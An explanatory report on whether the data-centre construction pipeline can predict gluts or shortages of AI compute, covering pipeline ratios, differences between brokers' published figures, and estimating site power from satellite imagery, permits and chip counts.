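# Predicting gluts and shortages of AI compute from the data-centre pipeline

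## What is the data-centre pipeline, and what would a glut or a shortage be?

A data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, that houses computers and their electrical and cooling equipment. AI data centres hold chips specialised for training and running AI models. The data-centre pipeline is all the capacity that companies have announced, have permits for or are building, but that is not yet operating. Large sites take a year or more to build, so the pipeline gives some early indication of how much computing power will exist later. Analysts often divide the pipeline by operating capacity to get a pipeline ratio.

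People who forecast AI progress follow these figures because computing power ("compute") limits the size of training runs and affects what users pay, and so influences how fast the technology improves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that the compute behind frontier models grows about fivefold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the largest machines had kept pace with training runs. They can continue to do so only if large new sites keep opening.

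### From bare land to working chips

The site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, illustrates the stages of a project, starting with land and power. In 2021 the city made a deal with Lancium, an energy and infrastructure company, for a planned bitcoin farm, and Lancium broke ground at the end of 2022, according to CommercialSearch's *Crusoe Builds AI Data Center in North Texas*. A 200 MW substation, the point where grid power enters the site, also dates from 2022. Many developers wait longest for this step because they first need a grid agreement, a utility's commitment to supply a given amount of power. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives a US average of four years for "time to power", against 18 to 24 months for the building's shell.

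Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a timeline drawn from satellite images, filings and company statements, shows land being cleared for the first two of eight buildings at the end of May 2024. The developer announced the project only on 18 July, describing a 200 MW first phase with 1.2 GW to follow (Crusoe, 2024), so anyone relying on press releases would have learned of the site weeks after work began. Permit applications can also reveal a project early. Developers apply for air-pollution permits for diesel backup generators and gas turbines, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that these applications often include the number of buildings, the generators' capacity and even blueprints, as Abilene's did.

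The cooling and electrical equipment come after the shell. By late June 2025 the first building had its chillers, the refrigeration units that carry heat outdoors. Converge Digest's *Crusoe Energizes Abilene Data Center Online with Oracle and NVIDIA GB200 Racks* reported that power had reached the first two buildings within a year of Crusoe's groundbreaking in June 2024, and that Oracle, the cloud company that owns the chips, began delivering racks of Nvidia processors in June 2025. Epoch AI puts the first building in full operation around 26 September and the second on 24 December. First power, first chips and full use came months apart, and Epoch AI notes that some companies call a site "operational" when it draws power and others when a computing cluster is online.

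The last stages are hard to see from outside, as the later buildings show. The third and fourth looked complete in a satellite image of 24 March 2026, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on 17 April, estimated that four buildings were already running. Five days later Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operational, which matches two buildings, and Epoch AI's timeline now has the other two starting in late May. In September Oracle reported that it had delivered six buildings. Epoch AI estimates a start date of around 1 November 2026 for the last two, based on the pace of an earlier building rather than any confirmation. Crusoe (2025) had aimed to complete them in mid-2026.

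Some of the capacity planned at Abilene changed hands before it was built. From mid-2025 Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI discussed enlarging the campus to about 2 GW, but the plan collapsed in March 2026. The Business Times' *Oracle and OpenAI end plans to expand flagship data centre* attributed this to financing and OpenAI's changing forecasts of its own needs. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* added that power for the extension was about a year away, by which time Nvidia would be selling a newer generation of chips. Microsoft then took the adjacent 900 MW site. These changes should have shortened a list of OpenAI's projects that month without affecting a list of building sites in Texas.

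Firms that sell data on the industry sort projects into stages of this kind, though their labels can mislead. DC Byte's *Glossary* (2024) gives the definitions of one such firm:

- "Early stage" capacity has been the subject of an announcement or of speculation, but still lacks land, power, government approval or some other requirement.
- "Committed" capacity has those requirements in place, or a developer with a strong record. It need not have a customer.
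- "Under construction" means that crews are installing the mechanical and electrical plant, a narrower sense than the everyday one.
- "Live" capacity can operate, whether or not a tenant has leased it.

### Megawatts, chips and landlords

The industry measures data centres by electrical power rather than floor area. Netzer (2021), writing for the data firm datacenterHawk, explains that a building with better cooling can hold twice as many servers on the same floor and earn more as a result. AI has widened these differences between buildings. A rack of recent Nvidia chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in other data centres.

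A data centre's power capacity is measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). One GW is 1,000 MW, roughly the output of one nuclear reactor. Each site has a figure for IT power, which is the most its computers can draw, and one for facility power, which also includes cooling, lighting and other overheads. Epoch AI puts facility power 20 to 50% higher than IT power. The eight buildings at Abilene have 824 MW of IT power and about 1.2 GW of facility power, so mistaking the first figure for the second would make the campus look a third smaller than it is. Both figures are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity because machines stand idle or need maintenance.

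Power is an imperfect measure of compute because newer chips do more work per watt. Compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed. Each H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power of any known AI data centre, 1,037 MW, and about 818,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has less power, 946 MW, but more compute, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months and the record for compute every seven, so they grow about 2.3 times and 3.3 times a year. Forecasters who measure the pipeline in gigawatts will therefore understate the growth in compute unless they also allow for better chips.

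In colocation, one company builds data-centre space and leases it to others. In a self-build, a large technology company builds for its own use. Most self-builds belong to the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud systems, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Abilene is leased space. Crusoe built it on Lancium's campus and leases it to Oracle, which, according to Baxtel, runs the capacity for OpenAI. *North America Data Center Report* (Batson, 2026), a survey by the property broker JLL, counted 39 GW of existing capacity in North America at the end of 2025, with 19 GW in leased space and 20 GW owned by hyperscalers.

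The split affects the two most common measures of demand. The vacancy rate is the share of existing leasable capacity that no tenant has leased. JLL reports 1%, but its total includes hyperscalers' own buildings, which have no space to let. The same empty space would be about 2% of leasable capacity alone. Absorption is the net growth in leased or occupied capacity over a period. In Netzer's example, a 10 MW data centre goes from 9 MW leased to fully leased in a quarter, so its absorption for that quarter is 1 MW.

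Publishers differ on whether net absorption includes leases for unfinished buildings, and the difference can be enormous. For the first half of 2026, CBRE's *State of the Market* (2026) gives net absorption of 1,456 MW in its eight primary markets. *Data center demand exceeds expectations as H1 2026 absorption hits record* (Steele, 2026) gives a figure from JLL, a rival broker, of 25 GW for all of North America. The wider geography explains part of the gap. But builders in North America completed only 9 GW in all of 2025, so tenants can hardly have moved into 25 GW of finished space in six months. Most of JLL's figure must be commitments to buildings that do not yet operate.

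### Three places where supply and demand can part

A glut, or overcapacity, means more capacity than users will take at prices that cover its cost. A shortage means that users who would pay such prices have to wait or go without. Buildings, powered halls and chips are separate kinds of data-centre capacity, and there can be a glut of one during a shortage of another.

A glut of buildings means finished space without tenants. Its signs are rising vacancy, falling rents and construction that goes ahead with few leases signed. In 2026 all three measures point to a shortage. CBRE reports a record-low vacancy rate of 1.4% in its primary markets and rents up by 4 to 8% in half a year, and tenants had already leased 80% of the space under construction. Batson concludes that such numbers are hard to reconcile with talk of a bubble. That holds for buildings, but if a tenant loses its own customers,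 the vacancy rate will not change until the lease ends or the tenant defaults.

Powered halls can also lack chips, because the tenant may be unable to get processors or may prefer to wait for the next generation. This surplus of halls is also a shortage of chips. In the opposite case, chips sit in storage because there is not enough power to run them, which is a shortage of powered halls. Vacancy rates miss both cases because the halls have tenants. Better evidence comes from chip makers' delivery times, unsold or uninstalled chips, and a long delay between a building's handover and its first computing work. Some delay is normal, however. Epoch AI allows 150 days by default between a finished roof and first operation, for fitting out the interior and installing racks.

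Finally, installed chips can lack paying work. The clearest sign of whether they do is the hourly price of renting one. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* relayed an October 2026 report by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that rents had risen since January by 160% for Nvidia's H200 and 35% for the older H100. Old chips normally lose value, so a rise across several generations suggests a real shortage. The level of prices is less certain than the direction. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared that $2.74 transaction index with a median advertised price of $3.53 in the same month.

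A glut could leave nearly every chip busy at prices that never repay the investment, so a lack of idle machines doesn't rule one out. An owner who has already spent the capital loses less by renting chips out cheaply than by switching them off. Epoch AI's database puts the capital cost of Abilene's first two buildings at $7.8 billion and their yearly operating cost at about $186 million, or 2.4% of the capital cost. Leased capacity may also go unused. CBRE describes the spread of "take or pay" clauses, under which a tenant may have to pay for 60 to 85% of its reserved power even if it draws less.

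These differences suggest that if demand for AI services weakened, rental prices for chips would probably fall first. Orders for new chips and leases would fall next, and vacancy in existing buildings might rise only much later. In a chip shortage, builders would have full order books, but data halls would sit unused for lack of chips, and prices for chips already running would be high.

### What a pipeline figure has to prove

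A leading indicator is a figure known early that improves a forecast beyond what current conditions and past growth would give. Improving the forecast is the harder requirement. Suppose a region has 10 GW of data centres and has long grown by 30% a year. Extending the trend gives a forecast of 13 GW for next year. If the pipeline also implies 13 GW, it adds nothing to the forecast, even if it proves accurate. If it implies 15 GW and the region reaches 15 GW, the pipeline has predicted 2 GW that the trend missed.

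The first of two tests for a pipeline ratio is whether it improves forecasts of how much capacity will open and when. This depends on construction, power, equipment and money, and on whether the listed projects are real. Such forecasts also have a limited horizon. Epoch AI includes planned sites only once construction has started, so it can identify most of them no more than two to three years ahead.

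The other test is predicting balance, which means predicting whether the new capacity will be too much or too little. In the same region, 10 GW is full and another 5 GW is correctly forecast to open, for a total of 15 GW. That same pipeline would lead to a glut of 2 GW if users want 13 GW in all at prices that cover its cost, or a shortage of 3 GW if they want 18 GW at those prices.

Developers build most when space is scarce, so heavy construction and tight markets tend to occur together. In the first half of 2026, capacity under construction in CBRE's primary markets reached a record 7,481 MW while vacancy fell to its record low. A forecaster therefore also cannot assume that a large pipeline makes a glut more likely. A high pipeline ratio would pass the balance test only if weaker conditions followed it and the forecaster had said in advance where to look for them: in vacancy and rents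 for buildings, in uninstalled stock for halls, or in rental prices for chips.

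## How is a pipeline ratio calculated, and why do published ratios differ?

Every pipeline ratio divides by existing capacity, K. The numerator is either U, the capacity under construction, or A, the capacity that companies have announced or have permits for but have not started to build. A region with 10 GW in operation, 6 GW under construction and 20 GW of unstarted plans has a U/K of 0.6 and an A/K of 2. Some publishers' "announced" totals include projects already under construction, so adding such a total to U counts those projects twice.

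Neither ratio is yet a forecast, because neither contains a date. A forecast also needs the share of each group that will be open by the date in question, and an allowance for projects that nobody has listed yet:

additions by a date = U × (share of U open by then) + A × (share of A open by then) + projects not yet listed

Suppose three-quarters of the region's 6 GW under construction (U) opens within a year, along with 2% of the 20 GW of plans (A) and 0.1 GW from unlisted projects. Additions come to 4.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 5 GW. Over three years, all of U might open, along with 30% of A and 5 GW from unlisted projects, for a total of 17 GW. Projects already under construction make up 90% of the one-year forecast but only about a third of the three-year one. U/K is therefore most useful over roughly the time it takes to build a data centre. For longer periods, forecasters depend on A/K and on guesses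 about projects that don't exist yet.

### The ratio that steady growth produces

A U/K of 0.6 or 0.7 sounds alarming, as if builders were about to swamp the market. But any industry that grows fast and builds slowly will show a high ratio all the time. Suppose capacity grows at a constant rate g a year, every building takes T years, and every project that starts also finishes. Everything that will open in the next T years must then be under construction today. Total capacity in T years will be K(1+g)^T, and U is the difference between that total and today's K. Dividing by K gives the steady-state ratio:

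U/K = (1+g)^T − 1

With growth of 34% a year and a build time of 1.8 years, the ratio is 1.34^1.8 − 1, or about 0.69. It is very sensitive to both inputs:

| Growth a year | T = 1 year | T = 1.5 years | T = 2 years | T = 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| 34% | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.41 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 1.02 | 1.56 | 3.10 |

CBRE's eight primary markets had 10,903 MW in operation and 7,481 MW under construction in mid-2026, a U/K of 0.69, and supply had grown by 33.7% in a year. Steady growth at that rate would produce this ratio if construction took 1.8 years. That build time is calculated from the ratio, so it needs checking against actual build times. Sightline Climate (2026), a market-intelligence firm, puts typical construction at 12 to 18 months, while Lovely's estimate for the shell alone was 18 to 24 months. At CBRE's growth rate, 18 months gives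 a steady-state ratio of 0.55 and 24 months gives 0.79. The observed 0.69 is therefore about what continued growth at the same rate would produce, and it is not evidence of overbuilding.

A ratio well above the steady-state level can mean that developers are starting projects faster, in which case supply will soon grow faster too. It can also mean that projects are running late. A stalled project stays in U and adds nothing to K, so delays raise the ratio even if starts haven't increased. Both may be happening. CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) reports that more projects are moving from planning into construction and that power constraints are lengthening completion times. A forecaster who sees the ratio rise should check starts and completions separately before predicting a wave of new supply.

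### From new supply to vacancy

Whether new supply loosens the market depends on how fast demand grows over the same period. Take a market with capacity K and vacancy rate v, so that tenants hold K(1 − v). If supply grows by a fraction s and demand by a fraction d, capacity becomes K(1 + s) and tenants want K(1 − v)(1 + d). Dividing the second by the first gives the new occupied share:

1 − new vacancy = (1 − old vacancy) × (1 + demand growth) / (1 + supply growth)

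If vacancy starts at CBRE's rate of 1.4%, and supply grows by 34% in a year while demand grows by 25%, the occupied share becomes 0.986 × 1.25 / 1.34 = 0.92 and vacancy rises to about 8%. Vacancy would rise nearly sixfold even though 25% annual demand growth would count as a boom in most industries. Each percentage point by which demand growth falls short of supply growth adds about 0.7 points to vacancy.

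The same formula gives a negative vacancy rate when demand exceeds supply. If demand grew by 50% and supply by the same 34%, the calculated rate would be about −10%, meaning that would-be tenants wanted 10% more space than existed. Actual vacancy can't fall below zero, because tenants can't occupy space that doesn't exist. Growth in leases is therefore a poor measure of demand growth in a full market. In CBRE's markets, occupied capacity could grow by at most 36% in a year when supply grew by 34%, however many customers were waiting.

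The identity also gives the growth in demand needed to keep vacancy constant for a given U/K. If everything under construction in CBRE's markets opened and nothing else did, supply would grow by 69%, and demand would have to grow by the same percentage over the same period to keep vacancy at 1.4%. If demand grew by 50%, vacancy would reach about 12%.

### Published ratios side by side

Published figures from mid-2025 to mid-2026 give U/K values from about 0.2 to about 1.5. The low end is based on *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026), in which the energy research firm BloombergNEF counted 23.1 GW of IT power under construction worldwide. Calculating a ratio from that count requires an existing-capacity figure from another source, such as JLL's estimate of 103 GW, reported in DCNN's *Global data centre build-out projected to require $3tn*. In *The data center boom* (2025),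 MSCI reports more than 47 GW under construction and expects it to expand global capacity by about half, which implies roughly 94 GW in operation.

| Publisher and date | Coverage | Existing (GW) | Under construction (GW) | U/K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batson for JLL, mid-2025 | North America, colocation | 15.5 | 7.8 | 0.50 |
| Arnold for BloombergNEF, September 2025 | World, IT power | 103 (JLL's estimate) | 23.1 | 0.22 |
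| MSCI, December 2025 | World | about 94 (implied) | 47 | 0.50 |
| Batson for JLL, end of 2025 | North America, leased and hyperscaler-owned | 39 | 35 | 0.90 |
| Sightline Climate, March 2026 | World, large sites due to open in 2026 | – | 5 | – |
| CBRE, mid-2026 | Eight North American markets, colocation | 10.9 | 7.5 | 0.69 |
| Steele for JLL, mid-2026 | North America, leased and hyperscaler-owned | 43–48 (estimate) | 66 | 1.4–1.5 |

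JLL reported 66 GW under construction in mid-2026 but gave no matching total for existing capacity, so the range in the last row is an estimate. Steele reports completions of more than 2 GW in Dallas-Fort Worth and 1.7 GW around Austin and San Antonio. These completions alone would raise the total from 39 GW six months earlier to about 43 GW. Even if builders had opened 9 GW across the continent in those six months, as much as in all of 2025, the total would be 48 GW and the ratio would still be about 1.4.

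Steady growth cannot explain a ratio that high. Capacity grew by about 30% in 2025, when 9 GW opened, and at that rate building would have to take more than three years to produce a U/K of 1.4. Capacity under construction also rose from 35 to 66 GW in six months, when steady growth would have taken it to 40. Either developers started a very large amount of work or JLL found projects that it had not counted before. *North America Data Center Report Midyear 2026* (Batson and Davalos, 2026) nevertheless forecasts that vacancy will stay near zero through 2028. If all 66 GW opens by then, demand would have to reach about two and a half times its present level for that forecast to hold.

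All these publishers have a commercial interest in the subject. As brokers, JLL and CBRE earn fees when tenants sign leases, owners sell buildings and developers borrow, so they benefit if tenants believe space is scarce and investors believe it will stay scarce. CBRE also develops data centres through its subsidiary Trammell Crow, which MSCI's *Capital Trends* (2026) lists among the leading developers of 2025. MSCI sells data and indexes to investors, and BloombergNEF sells research. Sightline released its figures in the announcement of a new newsletter. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, promotes its paid data-centre model in the article that disputes Sightline's count.

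A publisher's commercial interest probably affects how it interprets its numbers more than it affects the counts themselves. JLL, for example, cites its vacancy rate to play down talk of a bubble. Brokers also see leases that outsiders never do, which helps them count.

### Where the gaps come from

In the largest gap in the table, JLL counted 66 GW under construction in North America and CBRE counted 7.5 GW in the same half-year. The gap seems to arise mostly because the two brokers cover different markets and projects. JLL places 77% of its total in "frontier" markets, outside established centres such as Northern Virginia and Chicago. Excluding those leaves about 15 GW. Self-builds make up 28 of the 66 GW, and removing the same proportion from the 15 GW leaves just under 9 GW, close to CBRE's figure. This estimate is rough because it assumes that self-builds are as common in established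 markets as elsewhere.

Which markets a source covers affects the ratio as well as the totals, because new markets start with very little capacity. West Texas had 200 MW in operation at the end of 2025, according to Batson, and has since attracted more frontier construction than any other area. A single large campus there can have more capacity than everything already operating. The same effect appears on a smaller scale in CBRE's eight markets, where the overall U/K is 0.69, but Atlanta has 1.6, Northern Virginia 0.54 and the other six together 0.47.

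The choice of power unit has little effect on a ratio if a publisher uses IT power for both U and K, or facility power for both, because the overheads roughly cancel. Mixing the units distorts the ratio. If overheads are 20 to 50% of IT power, dividing construction in CBRE's markets, measured in facility power, by existing capacity, measured in IT power, would turn a true ratio of 0.69 into one between 0.83 and 1.03. Units cannot explain why MSCI's world total is twice BloombergNEF's. Converting the BloombergNEF total of 23.1 GW, reported by Arnold, to facility power gives 28 to 35 GW, still far short of MSCI's 47 GW. The conversion may also be inappropriate, since MSCI ranks developers by IT power.

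Timing may explain part of the difference. Arnold found that 3.8 GW entered construction in the third quarter of 2025, 16% less than in the previous quarter, and attributed the drop to late reporting of new starts rather than a slowdown. But a few months of missing starts would add only a few gigawatts.

A bigger source of difference is probably how publishers count campuses, which developers build in phases. Some may count only the buildings under construction, while others count the whole site. BloombergNEF's 831 sites average 28 MW, which suggests that it counts many small projects or single phases. JLL tracks more than ten projects of at least 1 GW, which alone would account for over 10 of its 35 GW at the end of 2025. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana should reach 5 GW when complete, according to MSCI. Counting all of it from the start of construction would add the equivalent of a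 fifth of BloombergNEF's world total.

Counting whole campuses also lengthens the apparent build time. At Abilene, the first building took about 15 months from groundbreaking to full operation. If a publisher had listed all eight buildings from June 2024, the last two would have counted as under construction for nearly two and a half years, and the campus average would be roughly two years. With growth of 34% a year, the steady-state ratio is 0.44 for a build time of 15 months and 0.80 for two years. Two publishers could therefore correctly report very different ratios for the same construction.

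Trackers define the start of construction differently. Some would count Abilene once bulldozers cleared the land, while DC Byte, which uses a narrower definition, would count it only later. Sightline Climate's figures show how much the definition matters. Sightline classed 5 of the 16 GW due to open in 2026 as under construction, and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that up to 11 GW showed no signs of construction. Yet Sightline considered only 30 to 50% of the 16 GW unlikely to open in time, leaving 8 to 11 GW to open on schedule. Even if all 5 GW under construction opened, another 3 to 6 GW would have to come from sites where Sightline had seen no work by late February. Building takes 12 to 18 months, so those sites could hardly open by December unless crews were already at work on some of them. Either they were, or Sightline was too optimistic.

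SemiAnalysis, citing its own Vision Model, argues that the denominator behind the headline claim about delays is wrong by multiples. It also reports Sightline's figures as 5 GW under construction out of roughly 12 GW due in the United States, whereas Sightline's own release gives 5 GW out of 16 GW worldwide. Both can be right only if nearly all of the 5 GW under construction is in the United States. The 5 GW covers only data centres due to open in a single year, so it cannot be compared directly with JLL's 35 GW, which includes buildings due in later years.

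Publishers also differ on what counts as existing capacity. The data firm datacenterHawk reported 77 GW of colocation worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, but InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026) explains that this covers space "built or preleased", so it includes unfinished halls that tenants have already leased. A further 9.4 GW was under construction and still available to lease. Dividing 9.4 by 77 gives a U/K of 0.12, far below the true figure, because the 77 GW already includes most of the capacity under construction. Readers could easily make this mistake from TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026), which covers the same survey but gives 9.2 GW and describes it simply as still under construction.

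This definition also makes the vacancy rate look lower. The rate fell from 3.5% to 1.8% as the total grew from 51 to 77 GW. Multiplying the rates by the totals shows that empty space fell from about 1.8 to 1.4 GW, or by roughly a fifth. Most of the fall in the rate came from the larger total, which includes buildings that tenants cannot yet enter.

Announced totals vary even more. According to T&D World's *U.S. Data Center Development Faces New Challenges Amid Slowing Growth* (2026), the research firm Wood Mackenzie put the disclosed US pipeline at 241 GW at the end of 2025, up from 93 GW a year earlier. JLL's global estimate implies about 46 GW of existing US capacity, so the pipeline was about five times as large. About a third of the 241 GW was already under active development, so this ratio is not a pure A/K. Sightline Climate tracks 190 GW worldwide at sites of more than 50 MW announced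 since 2024, a little under twice JLL's figure for all existing capacity. For North American colocation in mid-2025, Batson listed 31.6 GW as planned, which gives an A/K of 2.

A few giant proposals can dominate such totals. The largest planned project on MSCI's US map, Fermi America's campus in Amarillo, Texas, would have 11 GW of capacity, slightly more than all the data centres now operating in CBRE's eight primary markets. Including that project raises a publisher's A by 11 GW.

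Such totals also change with later revisions. According to Solar Builder's *U.S. data center development slows in Q1* (2026), developers added 36 GW to Wood Mackenzie's count in the first quarter of 2026, 19% less than in the previous quarter, and the disclosed total reached 331 GW. But adding 36 GW to the earlier total of 241 GW gives only 277 GW. The 19% fall also implies that developers added about 44 GW in the last quarter of 2025, while the earlier report gave 25 GW. Wood Mackenzie must have revised its older figures or widened what it counts, so the rise from 241 to 331 GW does not measure three months' announcements.

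### The break in JLL's series

JLL provides the clearest case of a publisher changing its own measure. Its report for mid-2025 covered only colocation and gave 15.5 GW of existing capacity with 2.3% vacancy. Its report six months later added hyperscalers' own buildings and more than 40 markets, and gave 39 GW and 1%. A reader who treated these figures as a single series would wrongly conclude that North American capacity had grown by 150% in half a year while the market became much tighter. Batson warns readers of the change and restates the historical series to match.

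In Columbus, Ohio, most of the apparent growth came from a change in what JLL counted. Its total for the city rose from 506 MW in mid-2025 to 3,541 MW at the end of the year. About seven-eighths of that increase, 2,622 MW, was hyperscaler-owned capacity that the earlier report had left out. Leased capacity rose by 413 MW, in line with the roughly 400 MW that Batson says developers completed there in those six months.

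The same change mostly explains the lower vacancy rate. Vacancy of 2.3% on 15.5 GW is about 0.36 GW of empty space. Even with no new leases, that much empty space would be 0.9% of 39 GW, which rounds to the 1% that JLL reported. The old colocation series peaked at 9.8% in the early 2020s, while the restated one never goes above 5%. Data Center Frontier's *Hyperscale and AI Demand Push North American Data Centers Toward Industrial Scale* (2026) describes the revision as a reset of the statistical baseline.

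The pipeline ratio, U/K, rose from 0.50 to 0.90 between the two reports, even though adding the self-builds lowered it. About 60% of the 35 GW under construction was for lease and 40% was for hyperscalers' own use. That makes roughly 21 GW against 19 GW of existing leased space, a ratio of 1.1, and 14 GW against 20 GW of existing hyperscaler-owned space, a ratio of 0.7. The rise must therefore have come from the extra markets, where most of the construction is, and from new projects started in the second half of 2025. JLL's two published totals are not enough to separate these causes, so a forecaster who wants to follow its ratio over time has to use the restated history and discard the earlier reports.

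## How can the pipeline be measured from public data?

A forecaster who doesn't want to depend on a broker's changing definitions can count the sites directly. Large data centres are visible in satellite images because they cover a lot of ground and most need rows of cooling equipment outdoors. Developers also usually have to apply for permits. Epoch AI has used these images and permits to build a free database of AI sites. SynMax, which sells analysis of satellite images to energy firms, has described how it uses similar images to predict opening dates.

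### Finding a site and dating its construction

Epoch AI starts looking for data centres in news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases, which often give a site's location only as a town or county. A newspaper report, for example, led Epoch AI to Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. Its researchers searched the county on Google Earth, found a large patch of newly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

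From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory. To tell them apart, Epoch AI looks for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators beside the building, and a substation. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), adds that a large building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse. FAS considers satellite images poorly suited to finding sites from scratch because recent ones are hard to obtain, so a list that starts from news reports will tend to omit small sites and those that nobody has written about.

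To date construction, Epoch AI mostly uses free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites. Each pixel is about 10 metres across, which is too coarse to show a cooling fan but fine enough to show cleared land and new roofs. The satellites pass often, so a researcher can find the last image without a roof and the first with one, and infer that the roof was built between those dates.

A data centre in the United Arab Emirates shows why announcements are worth checking against satellite images. In October 2024 Khazna, a Gulf developer, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman. FAS confirmed this with a Sentinel-2 image from the previous day, which shows the outline of the site and disturbed soil. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and FAS judges that the steel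 was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". It had originally promised a working data centre by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it was promising only a first phase, in December 2026.

Counting fans requires sharper images, with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, which usually cost money. FAS gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Tom's Hardware describes a 1,200-acre campus under construction in Shackelford County, Texas. That is about 5 square kilometres, so one image would cost around $75 at the lowest price and $1,500 at $300 per square kilometre. Someone with a small budget could date the construction from free images and buy a sharp one only after crews have installed the cooling equipment.

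### From cooling fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a site's cooling capacity limits how much computing it can run. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that estimates a unit's capacity from features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. It then applies two formulas:

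IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is a number slightly above 1 that allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is normally the energy a whole site uses over some period divided by the energy its computers use. Peak PUE is the most power the facility can draw divided by the most its computers can draw. Epoch AI expects peak PUE to be slightly higher than ordinary PUE because cooling systems work hardest on hot days. Without better evidence, it assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else.

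Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, gives a worked example. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates about 30 MW of cooling per tower, or 210.5 MW in total. A permit document for the building gives a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By an industry convention, 3 gallons per minute corresponds to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

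144,480 / 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. Both measure cooling capacity, which Epoch AI places between IT power and facility power. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the building's IT power would therefore be between about 175 and 210 MW.

The method fails if the researcher misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. A 30% error would have been harder to notice. The cooling model also doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, because they have no obvious fans on the outside. This limitation matters because one such data centre can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips.

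If a company reveals how many chips a site has, Epoch AI can estimate its power without looking at the cooling:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 in the formula accounts for computing equipment other than the AI servers. Epoch AI trusts the estimate based on the number of chips more than the one based on cooling, but companies seldom disclose that number. More often, Epoch AI has to use the formula in reverse, starting from the power and inferring the type of chip from sales data.

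### What permits and company statements add

The air-quality permits that can reveal a project early also help estimate its power. Multiplying the number of backup generators in an application by the capacity of each gives total backup power, which many developers size to match the site's peak demand. But some install much less, and Epoch AI finds this increasingly common at the largest AI sites. An estimate based on generators alone would therefore underestimate those sites the most.

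Developers also depart from their permits. FAS reports that the AI company xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs from April 2025 show 35. After complaints, the company began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Schedules can change too, as when Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. Access to permits also varies, since some local governments don't put them online and rules differ between countries.

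Utilities' statements can help fill the gaps. Memphis's utility published a satellite image of two substations at Colossus, marked with their capacities of 8 and 150 MW. FAS saw a third substation about as large as the 150 MW one and inferred a similar capacity, which matches the extra 150 MW the utility expected to supply.

Epoch AI compares as many of these sources as it can find. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, it had six estimates of facility power, based on reported figures, cooling equipment and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, or 1.1 to 1.5 GW for all eight buildings, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW per building. The choice of source could therefore change the power estimate by more than a third, even at one of the best-documented sites in the world.

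### How large are the errors?

According to Epoch AI's analysis, 80% of its IT-power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 MW, for example, the true value should be between 71 and 140 MW four times out of five. Based on product specifications, its estimates of cooling capacity could be off by as much as a factor of two. But in the two cases where Epoch AI learned the actual capacity, its estimates were almost exact, and in others the model gave 77 to 118% of a reference value. These comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted it using the same reference data.

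Errors at single sites matter less for a pipeline total, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. With about 100 sites of similar size and independent errors, the total would usually be within 3 or 4% of the truth. But errors shared across sites don't cancel. If the assumed cooling overhead is 10% too low, for instance, every estimate of IT power that depends on it is about 10% too high.

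Missing sites are a much larger problem. Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. To estimate the world total, a forecaster would have to multiply the database's compute by between 1.3 and 3.3. The database's 99 sites have 15.7 GW of IT power. They probably account for a smaller share of the world's AI power than of its compute, because the database concentrates on recent sites, whose chips do more work per watt.

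Coverage has also grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a database of 13 American sites with about 15% of the compute delivered worldwide. If coverage has roughly tripled since then, the database's total would have tripled even with no new chips installed. Tracking the same group of sites over time keeps added coverage from inflating the growth rate.

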